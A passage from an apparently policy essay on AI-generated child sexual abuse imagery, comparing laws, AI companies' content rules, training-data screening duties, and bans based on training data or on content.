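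Supporters of a California law passed in 2024 argued that AI-generated CSAM harms real children because developers had trained models on images of known victims. But the law does not require prosecutors to prove anything about training, so it also covers images from models trained without abuse imagery, and the supporters' argument does not apply to those images.

Tennessee took an approach closer to Britain's in 2025, making it a felony to knowingly produce, distribute or possess technology designed specifically to create AI-generated CSAM.

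### What AI companies tell their models

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, barred sexual content involving minors in every context, fictional or real, and in stories as well as pictures. The ban held even if a user claimed an educational or medical purpose, though the model could still discuss sex education. The document gave no separate reason for the rule. A later version from the same year listed the creation of CSAM as an example of child abuse, among the severe harms that OpenAI's models must never help to cause. This classifies all such material as harm without identifying who is harmed when the content is fictional.

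Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. It lists generating CSAM as one of a few "hard constraints", which are things Claude must never do, whatever a user says. Anthropic justifies the list as a whole, arguing that these acts are so harmful, or so contrary to widely shared values, that exceptions would almost never be worth making, and that a fixed rule is safer in such cases than case-by-case judgement. This is a reason for a rule without exceptions, but it does not settle whether a wholly generated image has a victim. The constitution does not define CSAM, but Anthropic's usage policy of 2025 also bars users from sexualising minors in fiction or role-play.

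Both companies' rules cover written stories about children who do not exist, so they go further than most criminal law. They also need less justification than a law, because a company that refuses to write a story punishes nobody. Premise 1, that conduct may be condemned or banned only if it harms or wrongs someone, limits what society may do to a person. A follower of Mill could oppose a law against a drawing and still think a company is right to refuse to produce the drawing.

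Neither company bases its rule on training data, which makes sense because a developer that refused to generate abuse images only because its model had learned from real ones would have no reason to refuse after retraining the model without them. But a company's rules can protect people only while the company controls the model.

### Duties to search the training data

Other rules apply to the training data. In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI signed principles written by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. They promised to source training data responsibly, remove any CSAM they found in it and report what they confirmed. The principles also call for keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, a precaution that Creţu and colleagues later tested.

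Some companies do search, since Amazon and others reported to NCMEC in 2025 that they had found abuse imagery in their training data. But those reports don't show how many developers kept their promise, because a company that reports nothing may have clean data or may not have looked. Companies that search also risk publicity that they could avoid by not checking. Amazon's reports, for example, made headlines.

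American law does little to correct this. Online services must report apparent CSAM once they know about it, but federal law does not require them to look for it. Possession is a crime only if the person knows about the images, so a developer who searches may turn an innocent mistake into knowing possession. People who promptly destroy or report what they find have a defence, but only if they had fewer than three images, and anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B would have had far more. In 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill that would have a federal agency write guidance on screening training data and would give developers who follow it some protection from liability.

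The other approach is to make developers disclose what they did with their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a general description of how the company tried to avoid or remove illegal content. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets, including whether the data contains personal information and how they cleaned it, but doesn't specifically require them to disclose anything about abuse images.

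A short public description of how a company checked its training data would give survivors, journalists and regulators a statement to verify, which they lack for most image models now. It would not prove that the model was trained without abuse imagery. But if the description left out comparison with lists of known abuse images, the company would find it harder to plead ignorance later.

### Training data or content

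A ban could cover all sexual images of children because of what they show, or only those made by models trained on real abuse imagery. The table compares the simplest form of each rule.

| Case | Ban based on training data | Ban based on content |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image from a model fine-tuned on survivors' recordings | Applies | Applies |
| Similar image from a clean model | Does not apply | Applies |
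| Obscene drawing made by hand | Does not apply | Applies if the law covers drawings |
| Abuse-trained model that has produced only landscapes | Can apply to the developer | Does not apply |

The best argument for a ban based on training data is that it protects identifiable people. A survivor can say that a developer used the recording of her abuse, and nobody has to show that a later viewer became more dangerous. The ban therefore satisfies premise 1, and it does not restrict novelists or cartoonists. It also gives developers a reason to check their training data, which users cannot do.

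The rule works much less well when applied to the images themselves. Two people could hold almost identical pictures and only one would be a criminal, because of a difference in training data that neither could see. Sellers could advertise images as coming from a certified clean model, so the law would have created a legal trade in them. Makers could evade the ban by training a second model on the output of one trained on real abuse imagery, and prosecutors could rarely prove what any model was trained on.

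A defender of a content-based ban can accept premise 1. Driving through a red light at an empty crossroads may endanger nobody, but we don't let drivers decide when the rule applies. Similarly, a realistic generated picture that stays on one person's computer may harm nobody, but police who find it must treat it as a possible recording of a child in danger. If such pictures were legal, people who held real recordings could claim they thought the recordings were generated. People who obey the ban give up very little, so it may be justified even if only some of these pictures lead to harm.

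The argument that generated images hinder investigations is strong for realistic images that people share. It is weaker for those kept at home, which take up investigators' time mostly because the law requires them to look. The US Supreme Court rejected a version of the argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. It also fails for cartoons, since no officer would mistake a cartoon for a recording. Anyone who wants to ban cartoons needs better evidence that they encourage abuse, or must openly defend legal moralism. British law partly reflects the difference, since possessing a drawing carries a lower maximum sentence than possessing a realistic image.

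The two kinds of rule work better together because each suits different people. A content-based rule can govern those who make, share or keep realistic images, and police can apply it without investigating a training set. A rule about training data can govern developers, who choose what to collect and should keep records of it. Only the training-data rule gives a survivor a claim of her own if no generated image ever shows her, and it could let a court order the developer to pay her or destroy the model. An offence like the British one can cover models made to generate abuse imagery, whatever they were trained on.

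For a ban that does not require a victim to work, lawmakers need to keep the reasons for it separate from the argument about training data. If they defend a ban on all generated child abuse images by pointing to the abuse images in LAION-5B, a defendant who used a model trained without such images can fairly answer that their reason does not apply to him.
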